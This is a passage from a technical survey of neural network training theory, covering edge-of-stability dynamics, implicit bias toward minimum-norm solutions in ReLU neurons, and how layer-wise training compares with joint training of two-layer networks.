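Large networks often train near the stability limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) documented that, when each step uses all the data, the curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, while the loss goes up and down but falls in the long run.

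Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, asked whether a network can learn something with large steps that it cannot learn with small ones. They began with the loss ℓ(vw), where ℓ is symmetric and bowl-shaped, with its minimum at zero, a slope of at most 1 and a curvature of 1 at the minimum. Suppose v is the larger weight. Small steps take w to zero and leave δ almost unchanged, so the final curvature is close to the starting δ. If δ starts above 2/η, w instead jumps back and forth across zero, and v shrinks until v² falls just below 2/η. With η = 0.1, training that starts at δ = 10 ends at a curvature of about 10, while training that starts at δ = 30 ends at about 20.

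Ahn and colleagues then applied the same reasoning to a small ReLU network with d inputs. One input carries a signal whose sign is the label, and all the inputs contain noise. A useful network needs a negative bias b in its hidden neurons, so that they respond only to the signal. They approximated early training by a model with two quantities, the bias b and a scaled sum A of the output weights. The loss in this model depends on A·g(b), where g(b) is the average ReLU output when the input is Gaussian noise.

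The result is a sharp threshold at η = 8π/d². Below it, A settles at zero and b moves only by order 1/d². Above it, A repeatedly overshoots zero. The updates to b never raise it, so every overshoot pushes it down. This shrinks g(b), and with it the curvature in A, until A can settle. At η = 10π/d², b ends below −0.087. If b were frozen at zero, A would keep overshooting, so the second layer becomes stable only because the first layer changes. In experiments on the ReLU network itself with d = 200, the transition occurred near η = 0.0006, close to the predicted 0.00063.

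The theorem covers the two-quantity model, which matches the ReLU network only early in training. It also assumes that the network already treats each input separately. Ahn and colleagues left open how a network learns the task when the signal directions are unknown.

Later work has mostly broadened the class of losses. *Product-Stability* proves convergence near the limit for losses ℓ(vw) whose derivatives at the minimum satisfy 3(ℓ‴)² > ℓ″·ℓ⁗. The usual loss for two-class problems satisfies this condition, but for the squared loss both sides are zero, so the theorem does not apply. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) gives a more general test that guarantees convergence from nearby starts when the step size is exactly at the limit, and an unbalanced minimum of ½(vw − 1)² passes it. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that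 in two-layer linear networks of any width, the alternation between two values appears just above the limit, as it does for one neuron.

Gan's general framework requires a loss with four continuous derivatives, although Gan presents it as directly applicable to real deep networks. The loss of a ReLU network lacks even two wherever an example with a nonzero error lies on a neuron's boundary. The theory can therefore describe a ReLU neuron between crossings but cannot rule out a fatal crossing. Neither Gan nor Hofmann explains why the curvature of large networks rises to the limit.

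### Momentum, Adam and mini-batches

The exact thresholds above are for plain gradient descent on all the data. Practical training usually adds momentum, which repeats a fraction β of the previous move at every step. For the standard "heavy-ball" form, the local stability limit becomes 2(1 + β)/(v² + w²). With β = 0.9 and v = w = 1, the limit rises to 3.8 for each layer alone and 1.9 for both together, so the per-layer analysis still overestimates the joint limit by a factor of two.

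A higher local limit doesn't make a neuron safer, because momentum can carry it across a boundary after the gradient has reversed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, from suitable starting points, their classifier stays active with step sizes up to 1 without momentum, but only up to (1 − √β)² with it, which is about 0.003 at β = 0.9. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so larger steps may also be safe. No comparable result replaces the 1.598 threshold.

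Adam changes the problem more because it scales each weight's step separately. In its simplest form, with no averaging over past steps, Adam moves v and w by equal amounts while both are positive. This preserves v − w instead of v² − w², so δ changes in proportion to the step size rather than its square.

Adam also has no fixed stability limit of the kind derived above. In *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, Fong and Yang (2026) show that as the gradients shrink, Adam's effective steps grow until training becomes unstable. The gradients then grow and the steps shrink again. They prove versions of this feedback mainly for quadratic losses. In a range of real networks, they observe successive gradients pointing in nearly opposite directions, as the feedback predicts. Liu used Adam, so the thresholds for plain gradient descent cannot explain Liu's finding that a learning rate of 0.4 killed a neuron.

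Mini-batches, small random samples of the data used for each step, add noise. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that smaller batches can only lower the stability limit, although at moderate batch sizes the limit is very close to its full-data value. This result covers stability near a minimum, but a neuron can die far from one.

Noise also changes how the imbalance drifts. Hofmann adds a fresh random error to the label at every step, so r never settles at zero and the balancing never stops. With η = 0.5 and errors of standard deviation 0.1, a small imbalance shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per step. The same noise can occasionally kill a neuron at step sizes below 1.598.

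Sampling noise can have the opposite effect. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders*, study two-layer linear networks that compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. The hidden layer is too small for perfect reconstruction, so some error remains. At the best solution, this error produces a mini-batch gradient for the second layer but never for the first. Each step therefore increases the second layer's squared size, and the imbalance between the layers grows until the curvature reaches the stability limit, while the network's function stays essentially the same. Preliminary experiments with ReLU versions show a similar drift.

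## Which zero-loss solution training selects

When many settings of the weights fit every label, the one that training reaches depends on the path it takes. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews attempts to characterise implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some of these solutions rather than others. This matters in practice because large networks have far more weights than training examples and still tend to do well on new data. Researchers suspect that gradient descent favours simple solutions even when nothing in the loss rewards simplicity.

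### The hope for a single function R

Researchers hoped to find a function R of the weights such that, among all settings with zero loss, training ends at the one where R is lowest. They could then use R to predict the outcome without following the training. If R measured something like the size of the weights, standard theorems would also turn a low R into a guarantee about performance on new data.

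Linear regression has such a function. For the model x ↦ w·x, gradient flow ends at the zero-loss solution closest to its starting point, so R(w) = ‖w − w(0)‖. The earlier dataset has one input, (1, 0), with label 1. Training on it from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), and training from (0, 5) ends at (1, 5), because the input's second coordinate is 0 and so the second weight never changes.

Vardi reviews similar proofs for classification with the logistic loss, covering a broad class of ReLU networks. Once training from any starting point reaches a small enough loss, the weights grow without bound, and their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem of separating the classes with the smallest possible weights. With the squared loss, the weights usually converge to finite values that depend on where they started.

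The linear result extends to a single neuron if its activation is strictly increasing, like the leaky ReLU. Vardi and Shamir prove that if gradient flow converges to zero loss, it converges to the closest zero-loss solution. A strictly increasing activation produces the label yᵢ at only one value of w·xᵢ, so any two zero-loss solutions agree on every w·xᵢ, and their difference is perpendicular to all the inputs. Training, on the other hand, only ever adds multiples of the inputs to w. The path from w(0) to the final w(∞) is therefore at right angles to the line from w(∞) to any other solution w′, and Pythagoras gives

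‖w′ − w(0)‖² = ‖w(∞) − w(0)‖² + ‖w′ − w(∞)‖²

No other solution can be closer to the start.

With a ReLU, this argument fails on examples labeled zero. A positive label still fixes w·x, but a label of zero requires only that w·x be zero or negative, so two zero-loss solutions can give different values of w·x on such an example.

### Three examples that rule out the shortest solution

Vardi and Shamir's counterexample has three inputs with three coordinates each. The inputs are the rows of the matrix

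| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Third coordinate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 16 |
| Example 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Example 3 | 0 | γ | γ | 0 |

where γ is zero or positive and sets the length of the third input. The first two labels force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The third example then requires γ(w₃ − 1) ≤ 0, which every w₃ up to 1 satisfies. All the points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 are therefore zero-loss solutions whatever the value of γ, and the shortest is (5, −1, 0).

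Training starts at w = 0, with the ReLU's slope at zero taken to be 1 so that w can change. Vardi and Shamir prove that gradient flow reaches zero loss in each of the following cases, but at different values of w.

| γ | Final value of w₃ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | Between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | Between −0.22 and −0.20 |

At the start, the errors on the first two examples push w in the direction 16·(3, −1, 0) + 18·(4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0). The second weight, w₂, therefore rises at first, although it has to end at −1. With γ = 0, it climbs to about 0.42 before falling. With γ above zero, this rise makes w·x positive on the third example, whose label is zero, and the resulting error pushes w₂ and w₃ down together. Once w₂ has fallen far enough for w₂ + w₃ to reach zero, the third example stops contributing to the gradient. The first two inputs have a zero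 in the third coordinate, so w₃ no longer changes.

The final w₃ comes entirely from an example that is inactive at the end. That example does not affect the shortest solution, because (5, −1, 0) already satisfies its requirement by a margin. A longer third input pushes w harder while it is active, so w₃ ends lower as γ grows. The final w₃ approaches a limit of about −0.23, found by solving the equations for very large γ. In that case, w₂ + w₃ stays near zero until the first two examples pull w away from the boundary.

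The slope convention at zero doesn't cause this. Starting a tiny distance from the origin in the direction (6, 1, 0) makes all three examples active without the convention, and training still reaches almost the same endpoints. The departure from the shortest solution is small, though. With γ = 5, the trained w is less than 0.1 per cent longer than (5, −1, 0).

### Why R must be constant

Even this small departure rules out every informative R. Let A = (5, −1, 0) be the endpoint for γ = 0, and let B = (5, −1, −c), with c between 0.20 and 0.22, be the endpoint for γ = 5. Both points have zero loss on both datasets. Training on the first dataset ends at A, so R(A) ≤ R(B). Training on the second ends at B, so R(B) ≤ R(A). Therefore R(A) = R(B), even though B has the larger norm. No other point (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 can have a lower R than A.

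Vardi and Shamir then spread this equality over the whole space. Rotating all the inputs rotates the entire training path, and multiplying all the labels by a positive number multiplies every point on the path by the same number. The comparison between A and B therefore holds in every direction and at every size. Take any nonzero vector a, and any vector b at right angles to it whose length is k‖a‖, where k = c/√26, or about 0.04. Then

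R(a + b) = R(a), and R(a) ≤ R(a + βb) for every β ≥ 0

Two conclusions follow.

- R depends only on length. In three dimensions, the points a + b form a small circle around the tip of a. If two vectors have the same length and lie within a few degrees of each other, their circles meet, and R at the meeting point equals R at both vectors. A chain of such pairs connects any two vectors of equal length.
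- R doesn't depend on length either. Adding b makes a vector a little under 0.1 per cent longer without changing R. Repeating the step often enough reaches a length beyond any chosen one, still with the same R. By the inequality above, R never falls as the length increases, so it can't have changed anywhere in between.

R is therefore constant everywhere except possibly at the origin, which the argument doesn't cover because it starts from a nonzero vector. Padding the three inputs with zeros extends the proof to any higher dimension.

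A constant R is technically correct because every solution minimises it, but it cannot be used to predict which solution training selects. The theorem also does not rule out an R that depends on the data. Vardi and Shamir point out that, without further conditions, such an R is trivial to construct, because it could be 0 at whatever point training reaches and 1 everywhere else. They suggest looking for an R that depends on the data in some simple way, or one that is only approximately correct.

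### At most twice the shortest distance

For the single neuron, Vardi and Shamir find an approximate answer themselves. If gradient flow converges to a zero-loss solution, then

‖w(∞) − w(0)‖ ≤ 2 · ‖w* − w(0)‖

where w* is the zero-loss solution closest to the start. The proof takes two lines. Under gradient flow, the distance from w to any zero-loss solution never grows, for the same reason that the student never moves away from its teacher. So w(∞) is no further from w* than w(0) was. The journey from w(0) to w(∞) can be no longer than a detour through w*, and each leg of that detour is at most ‖w* − w(0)‖.

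This bound holds for any activation that never decreases. For a neuron that starts at zero, it means the trained weights are at most twice as long as the shortest ones that fit the data. That is enough for the usual guarantees about performance on new data, which worsen only gradually as the weights get longer. In the three-example dataset, the bound is 10.2 and the trained length is about 5.10. For this model, then, not having the exact R matters little in practice.

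The proof fails when v is also trained, because the weights can then move away from a zero-loss solution while the loss falls. Take one input of 1 with label 1, and start at v = w = 2. Gradient flow ends at v = w = 1, as balance requires. The pair v = 4, w = ¼ also has zero loss, but its distance from the weights grows from 2.66 at the start to 3.09 at the end.

### With two layers, R can express only balance

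For the one-hidden-neuron network, Vardi and Shamir start with w = 0 and v = ε > 0, and study the endpoint as ε shrinks to zero. Training conserves the imbalance v² − ‖w‖², which starts at ε², so the endpoint becomes balanced in the limit, with v = ‖w‖. The function R = |v² − ‖w‖²|, for example, expresses this restriction, because it is zero at every limiting endpoint and positive at every unbalanced setting of the weights.

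However, balance does not determine which function the network computes. Let u = vw be the weights of the equivalent single neuron. Every nonzero u has exactly one balanced setting with positive v, namely v = √‖u‖ and w = u/√‖u‖, so a preference for balance determines only how u is split between the two layers.

Vardi and Shamir reuse the three examples to show that R can't express anything more. On balanced settings, R is in effect a function of u, and the rotation and rescaling arguments still apply. Multiplying the labels by α now multiplies both layers by √α, and therefore u by α. If training again selects different points (5, −1, s) for different γ, then R must be constant on all balanced settings other than zero.

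Vardi and Shamir assume that for γ = 0 and γ = 5, gradient flow reaches zero loss from every small enough ε, and that for γ = 5 the final u₃ approaches a negative limit as ε shrinks. To support this assumption, they simulated training on both datasets, running gradient descent with a step size of 0.00001 from six starting values of ε between 1 and 0.00001. Every run reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁵, and with γ = 5 the final u₃ appeared to settle at a negative value as ε fell. The paths of u looked similar to those of the single neuron but were not identical.

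Part of the assumption can be proved without simulation. Conservation keeps v positive, and the third example can only push w₃ down, so u₃ must end below zero for every positive ε. Simulation is needed to support the other parts, that training converges and that u₃ doesn't approach zero as ε does. The evidence is good, since u₃ was stable over a range of very small initializations. But the two-layer theorem still depends on an empirical premise, whereas the single-neuron result is fully proved.

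### How the starting balance enters R when R exists

An informative R can exist even when two layers are trained. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) found explicit formulas for such an R in two-layer linear networks and in a leaky ReLU neuron with a trained output weight. Varying the speed during training changes when the weights reach each point but not where they end, so they chose a speed that puts the equations in a form from which they could read off R.

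For the linear network x ↦ v(w·x) with positive v, the method gives simple formulas in three cases. As an example, suppose the input is (1, 0) with label 1 and training starts at u(0) = (0.3, 0.4). The vector û(0) is u(0) rescaled to length 1.

| Layer imbalance δ | R(u) | Final u in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Large and positive | ‖u − u(0)‖² | (1, 0.40) |
| Zero | ‖u‖^(3/2) − 1.5 · (u(0)·u)/√‖u(0)‖ | (1, 0.61) |
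| Large and negative | ‖u‖ − û(0)·u | (1, 1.33) |

The first and last rows are limits. All three networks start as the same function and fit the same label, yet they give different outputs on every new input whose second coordinate isn't zero. With a large positive imbalance, u takes the shortest route to zero loss, as it would if v were frozen at 1. With a large negative imbalance, w is so long that its direction barely changes, so u grows without turning. A ReLU neuron would end at the same three points, because it stays active on this input throughout training.

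The form of R depends on the relative sizes of the two layers at initialization, so R cannot be attributed to either layer alone. As a balanced initialization shrinks towards zero, the second term in the middle row vanishes and training selects the shortest u.

A strictly increasing activation no longer guarantees that an R exists once v is also trained. *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the sigmoid, a smooth activation that rises from 0 to 1. The network is v/(1 + e^(−wx)), with a single input x. There are two datasets of one example each: the first has input 1 and label 1, and the second has input 12.307 and label 1.4. Each dataset has a curve of zero-loss settings, since a larger v can make up for a smaller sigmoid output. The two curves cross twice, near (w, v) = (0.08, 1.92) and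 (0.92, 1.40).

Zhang and colleagues start both runs at w = 0.922 and v = 2.868. On the second dataset, the large input puts the sigmoid on its flat upper part, so w barely changes and v falls to about 1.40. On the first dataset, both weights fall, and training ends at the other crossing. Each endpoint fits both datasets, so R must have the same value at both endpoints and can't determine which one training reaches.

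This conclusion is weaker than Vardi and Shamir's because it forces R to be equal at two points, not everywhere. Zhang and colleagues need specially constructed activations to extend the equality to infinitely many points. But the result does show that the ReLU's flat side isn't the only obstacle. For the sigmoid, a label determines w·x when v is frozen, but when v is trained it determines only a product of two factors, and the perpendicularity argument fails.

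### Data that restore the minimum norm

The three-example dataset is a counterexample only because it has a zero label. If every label is positive and a single ReLU neuron starting at w = 0 reaches zero loss, it finds the shortest solution, whatever the angles between the inputs. This is because its values w·xᵢ match the labels exactly and w is a linear combination of the inputs, the same two conditions that determine the shortest solution in linear regression. The same argument shows that the one-hidden-neuron network started at w = 0 finds the shortest u.

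Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, allow labels of both signs but require all the inputs to be orthogonal to one another. In the counterexample, fitting the first two examples temporarily activates the neuron on the third. Orthogonality removes this interaction, because moving w along one input doesn't change w·x for any other.

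Boursier and colleagues train both layers of networks with many hidden neurons, starting from small, balanced weights. They prove that gradient flow reaches zero loss and that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, the endpoint has the smallest sum of squared weights of any zero-loss network. The final network is equivalent to one with two hidden neurons. One points along the sum of the positively labelled inputs and the other along the sum of the negatively labelled ones, with each input multiplied by the absolute value of its label. While the weights are still tiny, neurons turn towards these two directions. One group then grows until it fits its labels, and training slows near a saddle point before the other group does the same.

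In one experiment, 60 neurons learn to output −1 at the input −0.5 and 1 at the input 2, with a second coordinate of 1 that acts as a bias. Training doesn't find the straight line with slope 0.8 that fits both points. The minimum-norm network follows that line between the two points and has half its slope beyond them. Its squared weights sum to about 2.7, compared with at least 4 for any network that computes the line everywhere.

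The theorem needs at least one neuron with a positive output weight that starts out active on all the positively labelled inputs, and a corresponding one for the negative labels. With 20 positive labels and a random start, a given neuron has about a one in two million chance of meeting the first requirement, so the required width grows exponentially with the number of examples. Boursier and colleagues say that the theorem's condition is both necessary and sufficient for reaching the minimum norm. They expect that training narrower networks will still reach zero loss, but with larger weights than necessary.

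They also believed that the minimum-norm result would hold beyond orthogonal inputs, except in degenerate cases like Vardi and Shamir's. Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) found otherwise in *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*. In their setting, a single-neuron teacher supplies the labels, every input lies within 45 degrees of the teacher's weights, and the inputs vary in every direction. A network of any width converges to zero loss from a very small balanced initialization if at least one neuron with a positive output weight is initially active on some input. In the limit, every nonzero hidden neuron is a positive multiple of the teacher.

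Training ends with all the neurons sharing one direction, which is in one sense the simplest possible outcome. But for some arrangements of the inputs, Chistikov and colleagues construct a zero-loss network with two directions and a smaller sum of squared weights. They give an exact condition on the angles for when this happens. Training in this setting therefore keeps the number of directions low even when that conflicts with keeping the weights small. Because all the labels are positive, this conflict can arise only in a network with more than one hidden neuron.

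### Near-minimum norm in high dimensions

Lai and colleagues replace exactly orthogonal inputs with random inputs in very high dimension, which are nearly orthogonal, and train a single neuron by gradient descent with finite steps. The labels can be positive or negative, and their absolute values lie in a fixed range that excludes zero. A single neuron can't output a negative number, so it reaches the lowest possible loss by fitting the positive labels and outputting zero on inputs with negative labels. They compare the trained weights with w*, the shortest weight vector that does this.

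If the inputs spread equally in all directions, their dimension must exceed a large constant times n², where n is the number of examples, and must be higher still if the labels vary widely in size. The neuron must also start with a small positive output on every example. Under these conditions, with high probability, the neuron switches off for good on the examples with negative labels in the first step and stays active on those with positive labels. The rest of training is linear regression on the positively labeled examples.

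The endpoint is close to w* but equals it only when there are no negative labels. Lai and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the distance between them, both of order √(n₋/‖λ‖₁), where n₋ is the number of negative labels and ‖λ‖₁ is the average squared length of an input.

As in the three-example dataset, the gap arises because some examples change w before they stop contributing to the gradient. Suppose every label is 1 or −1 and the step size is η = c/‖λ‖₁. In the first step, each negatively labelled input changes w by a vector of length about c/√‖λ‖₁. These vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their sum has length about c·√(n₋/‖λ‖₁). Later steps change w only along the positively labelled inputs and leave this contribution nearly unchanged.

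Because w* also shrinks as the dimension grows, the gap should be judged relative to the length of w*. With n₊ positive labels, that length is about √(n₊/‖λ‖₁), so the relative gap is about c·√(n₋/n₊). If half the labels are negative, this is about c in any dimension. Lai and colleagues' theorem requires step sizes for which c lies between two positive constants, so the relative gap doesn't vanish in their setting. By this measure, their neuron can end further from the minimum norm than the neuron in the counterexample, where the relative gap was 4 per cent.

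The absolute distance matters more for predictions. If the inputs are spread equally in all directions, the trained neuron and w* give nearly the same output on a typical new input, but only because both outputs are close to zero. Much smaller steps should also narrow the gap, because the neuron would then become inactive on an example with a negative label after a much smaller change in its weights. The theorem doesn't cover steps that small.

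Lai and colleagues extend the result to two neurons with output weights fixed at 1 and −1, which can fit labels of both signs. The first neuron fits the positive labels and the second fits the negative ones. In the first training step, each neuron's weights are also changed by the other's examples. Part of that change remains, so the pair never has exactly the minimum norm.

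## Freezing layers or training them in turn: what is gained and lost

Analysing the training of both layers at once is hard even for one neuron, and most theorists who study wider networks avoid it. They usually analyse a simpler procedure that takes one or a few large steps on the first layer with the second frozen, then freezes the first layer and fits the second. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues call this split a common approximation in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023).

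### One step, then a fit

The one-hidden-neuron network is enough to show the procedure at work. Take Gaussian inputs, a teacher u of length 1, a student at 90 degrees to it, and an output weight v that is positive but tiny. The student's output is then negligible, so the error on each input is just minus the label. By the averages derived for the single neuron, one step of size η changes w by

ηv · (u/4 + ŵ/2π)

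If η is large enough to make this change much larger than the starting w, the new w points about 32 degrees away from the teacher. Fitting v then gives the best coefficient for that direction, 0.86, and a loss of 0.064. The loss started at about 0.25, and fitting v without the first-layer step would have reduced it only to 0.225, so the single step on w accounts for most of the improvement. With w then frozen, the loss stays at 0.064 however long v trains, whereas joint training takes it to zero. If v starts negative, the step turns w away from the teacher, and fitting v then reduces the loss by almost nothing.

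Wide networks benefit more from the procedure, because the final fit can combine many neurons. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) proves a result of this kind for highly redundant inputs. In its model, N hidden bits, each +1 or −1, determine the label through an arbitrary function f. The network receives only d numbers, divided into N groups, and each number is its group's bit multiplied by random noise. In the simplest case, each number is a copy of its group's bit, flipped with some probability. Gene measurements are a plausible real example, since many genes respond to the same few processes in a cell.

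In the theorem, N is fixed and the number of inputs, d, grows. Every group must account for a fixed share of the signal, and the total signal must grow in proportion to d. Training then reaches any chosen accuracy with high probability after one step on the first layer and a number of second-layer steps that doesn't depend on d. The number of examples needed grows like the square of log d. Raising d from a thousand to a million multiplies that number by about four, even though each hidden neuron has a thousand times as many weights.

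### Why separation makes the proof possible

Cornacchia and Massoulié start the second-layer weights so small that the network's output drops out of the first gradient. This leaves a correlation between labels and inputs, whose average they can compute explicitly. The first gradient step moves each neuron's weights towards a random combination of the group directions, so the neuron's input is effectively a single number computed from the hidden bits. Because the starting weights are random, bit patterns with different labels almost certainly give different numbers.

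The neurons then need boundaries between those numbers. The procedure draws new random biases for all the neurons and keeps them fixed, which ordinary training never does. With enough neurons, some boundary falls near each of the possible values, and a suitable choice of output weights reproduces f. Finding those weights is a convex problem, so standard theorems finish the proof. The proof never requires analyzing a first layer that is responding to a changing second layer.

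Using new examples in the second stage also makes the analysis easier, because the first-layer weights are statistically independent of them and ordinary probability estimates apply. When both layers train on one dataset for thousands of steps, the weights depend on the same examples that the proof has to average over.

These conveniences depend on restrictive assumptions. The main theorem needs 2^N hidden neurons, up to a factor that depends on the required probability of success. The activation must be a polynomial of degree at least 2^N, which is 8 for three hidden bits. Cornacchia and Massoulié prove a separate theorem for the ReLU, but it requires equal-sized groups of noisy copies, the same initial value for every first-layer weight, and an extra condition on f.

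### What the method has delivered

The best argument for layer-by-layer proofs is that they show how many examples training needs. When a label depends on only a few directions in the input, random features can't exploit this. Dandi and colleagues show that, with Gaussian inputs and one large gradient step on the first layer, a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d is necessary and sufficient to find one such direction. Finding several in a single step takes at least on the order of d² examples, and some directions need higher powers of d.

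Several steps, each on a new batch of order d, can do better if the target has the right structure. Two example targets are z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three of the inputs. In both cases the first step finds z₁. In the first target, once z₁ is known, the product z₁z₂ is linear in z₂, so the next step can find z₂. In the second, knowing z₁ doesn't help find z₂ or z₃, and no fixed number of such steps will find them. This explanation of why some tasks are easier than others would be hard to get from a loss curve.

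*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) extends the calculation to a second step, on networks whose width grows in proportion to the numbers of inputs and examples. A single step moves all the neurons in nearly the same direction, so the network can learn only one direction from it. The output weights stay frozen during the second step too. If the two step sizes grow like N^α₁ and N^α₂, where N is the number of hidden neurons, the second step adds α₂/(½ − α₁) directions, rounded down. For example, it adds two directions when α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.45.

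They also find that if the second step uses fresh examples, the network can learn only directions along which the target has a linear part. If the second step reuses the first batch, the network can learn other directions too, with suitable step sizes. Drawing new data between stages for technical convenience can therefore change what the network learns.

Daniely's hierarchy theorem is the most ambitious result of this type. Earlier proofs covered functions that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute, while Daniely's covers much deeper circuits. For any circuit of polynomial size, there is a learnable hierarchy that includes the circuit's output among its labels. However, the training data must also contain the intermediate labels. For example, an image of a car would come with labels for wheels, windows and curves, whereas real datasets usually give one label per image.

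In the cases that theorists have checked, the broad trends predicted by layer-wise analysis also appear when the layers are trained jointly. Cornacchia and Massoulié trained both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons to compute the product of three hidden bits. For large enough d, the number of examples needed stayed roughly constant, as the theorem predicts. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) reports a similar check for a layer-wise proof about transformers, the networks behind language models. When trained end to end, the model succeeded on an analogy task every time under two orderings of the training data and less than 1 per cent of the time under a third. Layer-wise training produced the same pattern. Such checks support a proof's conclusion, but not its account of how training reaches that result.

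### Does layer-by-layer training match joint training in practice?

*Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the smallest published difference in accuracy between training layers in turn and training them together. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, its network reached 80.75 per cent accuracy with layers trained in turn and 80.60 per cent with layers trained together. On STL-10, a related dataset, the figures were 77.30 and 77.14 per cent. These gaps are about the size of the variation between runs.

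However, this test is weaker than it sounds, because in both versions each layer follows its own local objective and no error signal passes back from later layers. Training the layers "together" means only that they all update at every step. Chen and colleagues attribute the tie to normalization. By their derivation, an update scales all of a layer's outputs by the same factor, and normalization removes that factor before the outputs reach the next layer. If so, their design already removes most of the coupling between layers, so updating them jointly can add little. For end-to-end backpropagation, which does send errors back through every layer, they list 93.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, a figure taken from other work.

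Mansur and Zylberberg made the more relevant comparison in October 2026. They trained networks of four and eight layers on CIFAR-10 without labels, either one layer at a time or end to end, and then measured how well the learned features separated the classes. Both methods used the same total number of passes through the data and the settings that worked best for end-to-end training.

End-to-end training was clearly more accurate than layer-wise training in narrow networks, but the gap closed as the networks got wider. Making the four-layer network 32 times wider raised the final accuracy of layer-wise training by 14.8 points and that of end-to-end training by 8.0. At that width, layer-wise training was more accurate in all three repetitions. Making the eight-layer network 16 times wider raised layer-wise accuracy by 12 points and end-to-end accuracy by almost nothing, which left the two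 nearly equal.

Part of this reversal comes from end-to-end runs getting worse late in training. In one such run at the greatest width, accuracy peaked at 77.4 per cent and ended at 75.4, while the layer-wise run reached 78.3 and stayed near it. When runs are compared at their peak accuracy, the four-layer gap nearly disappears and end-to-end training keeps its lead in the eight-layer network. In the widest four-layer network, end-to-end training still optimised the objective better, reaching a lower training loss, but a lower loss no longer meant more accurate classification.

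Other methods give each early layer a small extra network that stands in for the missing later layers. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to end-to-end training on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, using an extra classifier for each block of layers. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same idea to transformers, with separate losses for successive blocks and no gradient passing between them. These hybrids are useful in practice, but they support the main point that an early layer learns better when its training signal reflects what later layers will need.

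### Training both layers on a linear target

A direct test of layer-wise theory needs a problem where someone has worked out joint training in full. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, supply one. Their student has two hidden ReLU neurons,

x ↦ v₁·max(0, w₁·x) + v₂·max(0, w₂·x)

and it has to learn a linear function u·x of Gaussian inputs. Take u to have length 1. Since u·x = max(0, u·x) − max(0, −u·x), the student can fit the target exactly if one neuron points along u with a positive output weight and the other points along −u with a negative one.

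The loss has a continuum of places where training can stall. For v₁ positive and v₂ negative, Tinaz and colleagues prove that every stationary point is either a perfect fit or satisfies

v₁w₁ = (c + 1)u and v₂w₂ = −cu, with c > 0 or c < −1

A short calculation shows what has gone wrong at these points. When c is positive, both neurons point along u, and their outputs add up to (c + 1)·max(0, u·x) − c·max(0, u·x), which is max(0, u·x). The network is exactly right on half of the inputs and outputs zero on the other half. On the first half there is no error to correct. On the second, neither neuron is active, so neither receives a gradient. The loss is ¼, compared with ½ for a network that always outputs zero, and changing c leaves the function as it was. (When c is below −1, the halves swap roles.)

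These are *non-strict saddles*. The gradient is zero and some directions are flat, but no direction curves downwards. General theorems about escaping saddles rely on downward curvature, so they don't apply. In one simulation with the output weights frozen at 1 and −1, gradient descent reached the perfect fit when the neurons' initial weights were small, but ended at a saddle when they were near 1.5u.

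### Three phases, and the runs that stall

Tinaz and colleagues prove that joint training from a small random start avoids the saddles if v₁ and v₂ begin with opposite signs. Training needs only a constant times d examples, which is the best possible order, and uses the same examples at every step. The probability of failure is exponentially small in d.

Their proof follows training through three phases:

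- *Alignment.* The neurons turn towards u and −u while the weights are still small.
- *Growth.* Both layers grow together and the directions hold.
- *Refinement.* The remaining error shrinks exponentially.

The equations for small weights explain the first two. With unlimited data and an output near zero, the error on each input is −u·x, and its average over any neuron's active half gives

dw/dt = ½vu and dv/dt = ½p, where p = w·u

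Adding and subtracting these shows that v + p grows like e^(t/2) while v − p decays. In high dimension a random w is almost perpendicular to u, so p starts out much smaller than v, and the neuron turns towards u if v is positive and towards −u if v is negative. Each layer then speeds up the other. If the weights start at scale σ, growth takes a time of order ln(1/σ), compared with 1/σ² if v is frozen at σ. For σ = 10⁻⁴, these are about 9 and 100 million.

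The same equations show why some runs fail. If v₁ and v₂ are both positive, both neurons turn towards u, the network never outputs a negative number, and the loss stalls at ¼. In experiments with d = 100, Tinaz and colleagues saw runs stall only when v₁ and v₂ had the same sign, which happens half the time. Their theorem therefore fixes the signs in advance. Stalling is less common with more neurons, since four random signs all agree only one time in eight.

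With unlimited data and tiny output weights, one large first-layer step of the layer-wise procedure takes each w close to ½ηvu, which already points in the right direction. Fitting the output weights then brings the loss nearly to zero if the signs differ, and to ¼ if they agree. A couple of lines of analysis are therefore enough to predict both outcomes correctly, including the failure. But the procedure skips the region containing the saddles, so analyzing it can't show that ordinary training avoids them, or how long that takes.

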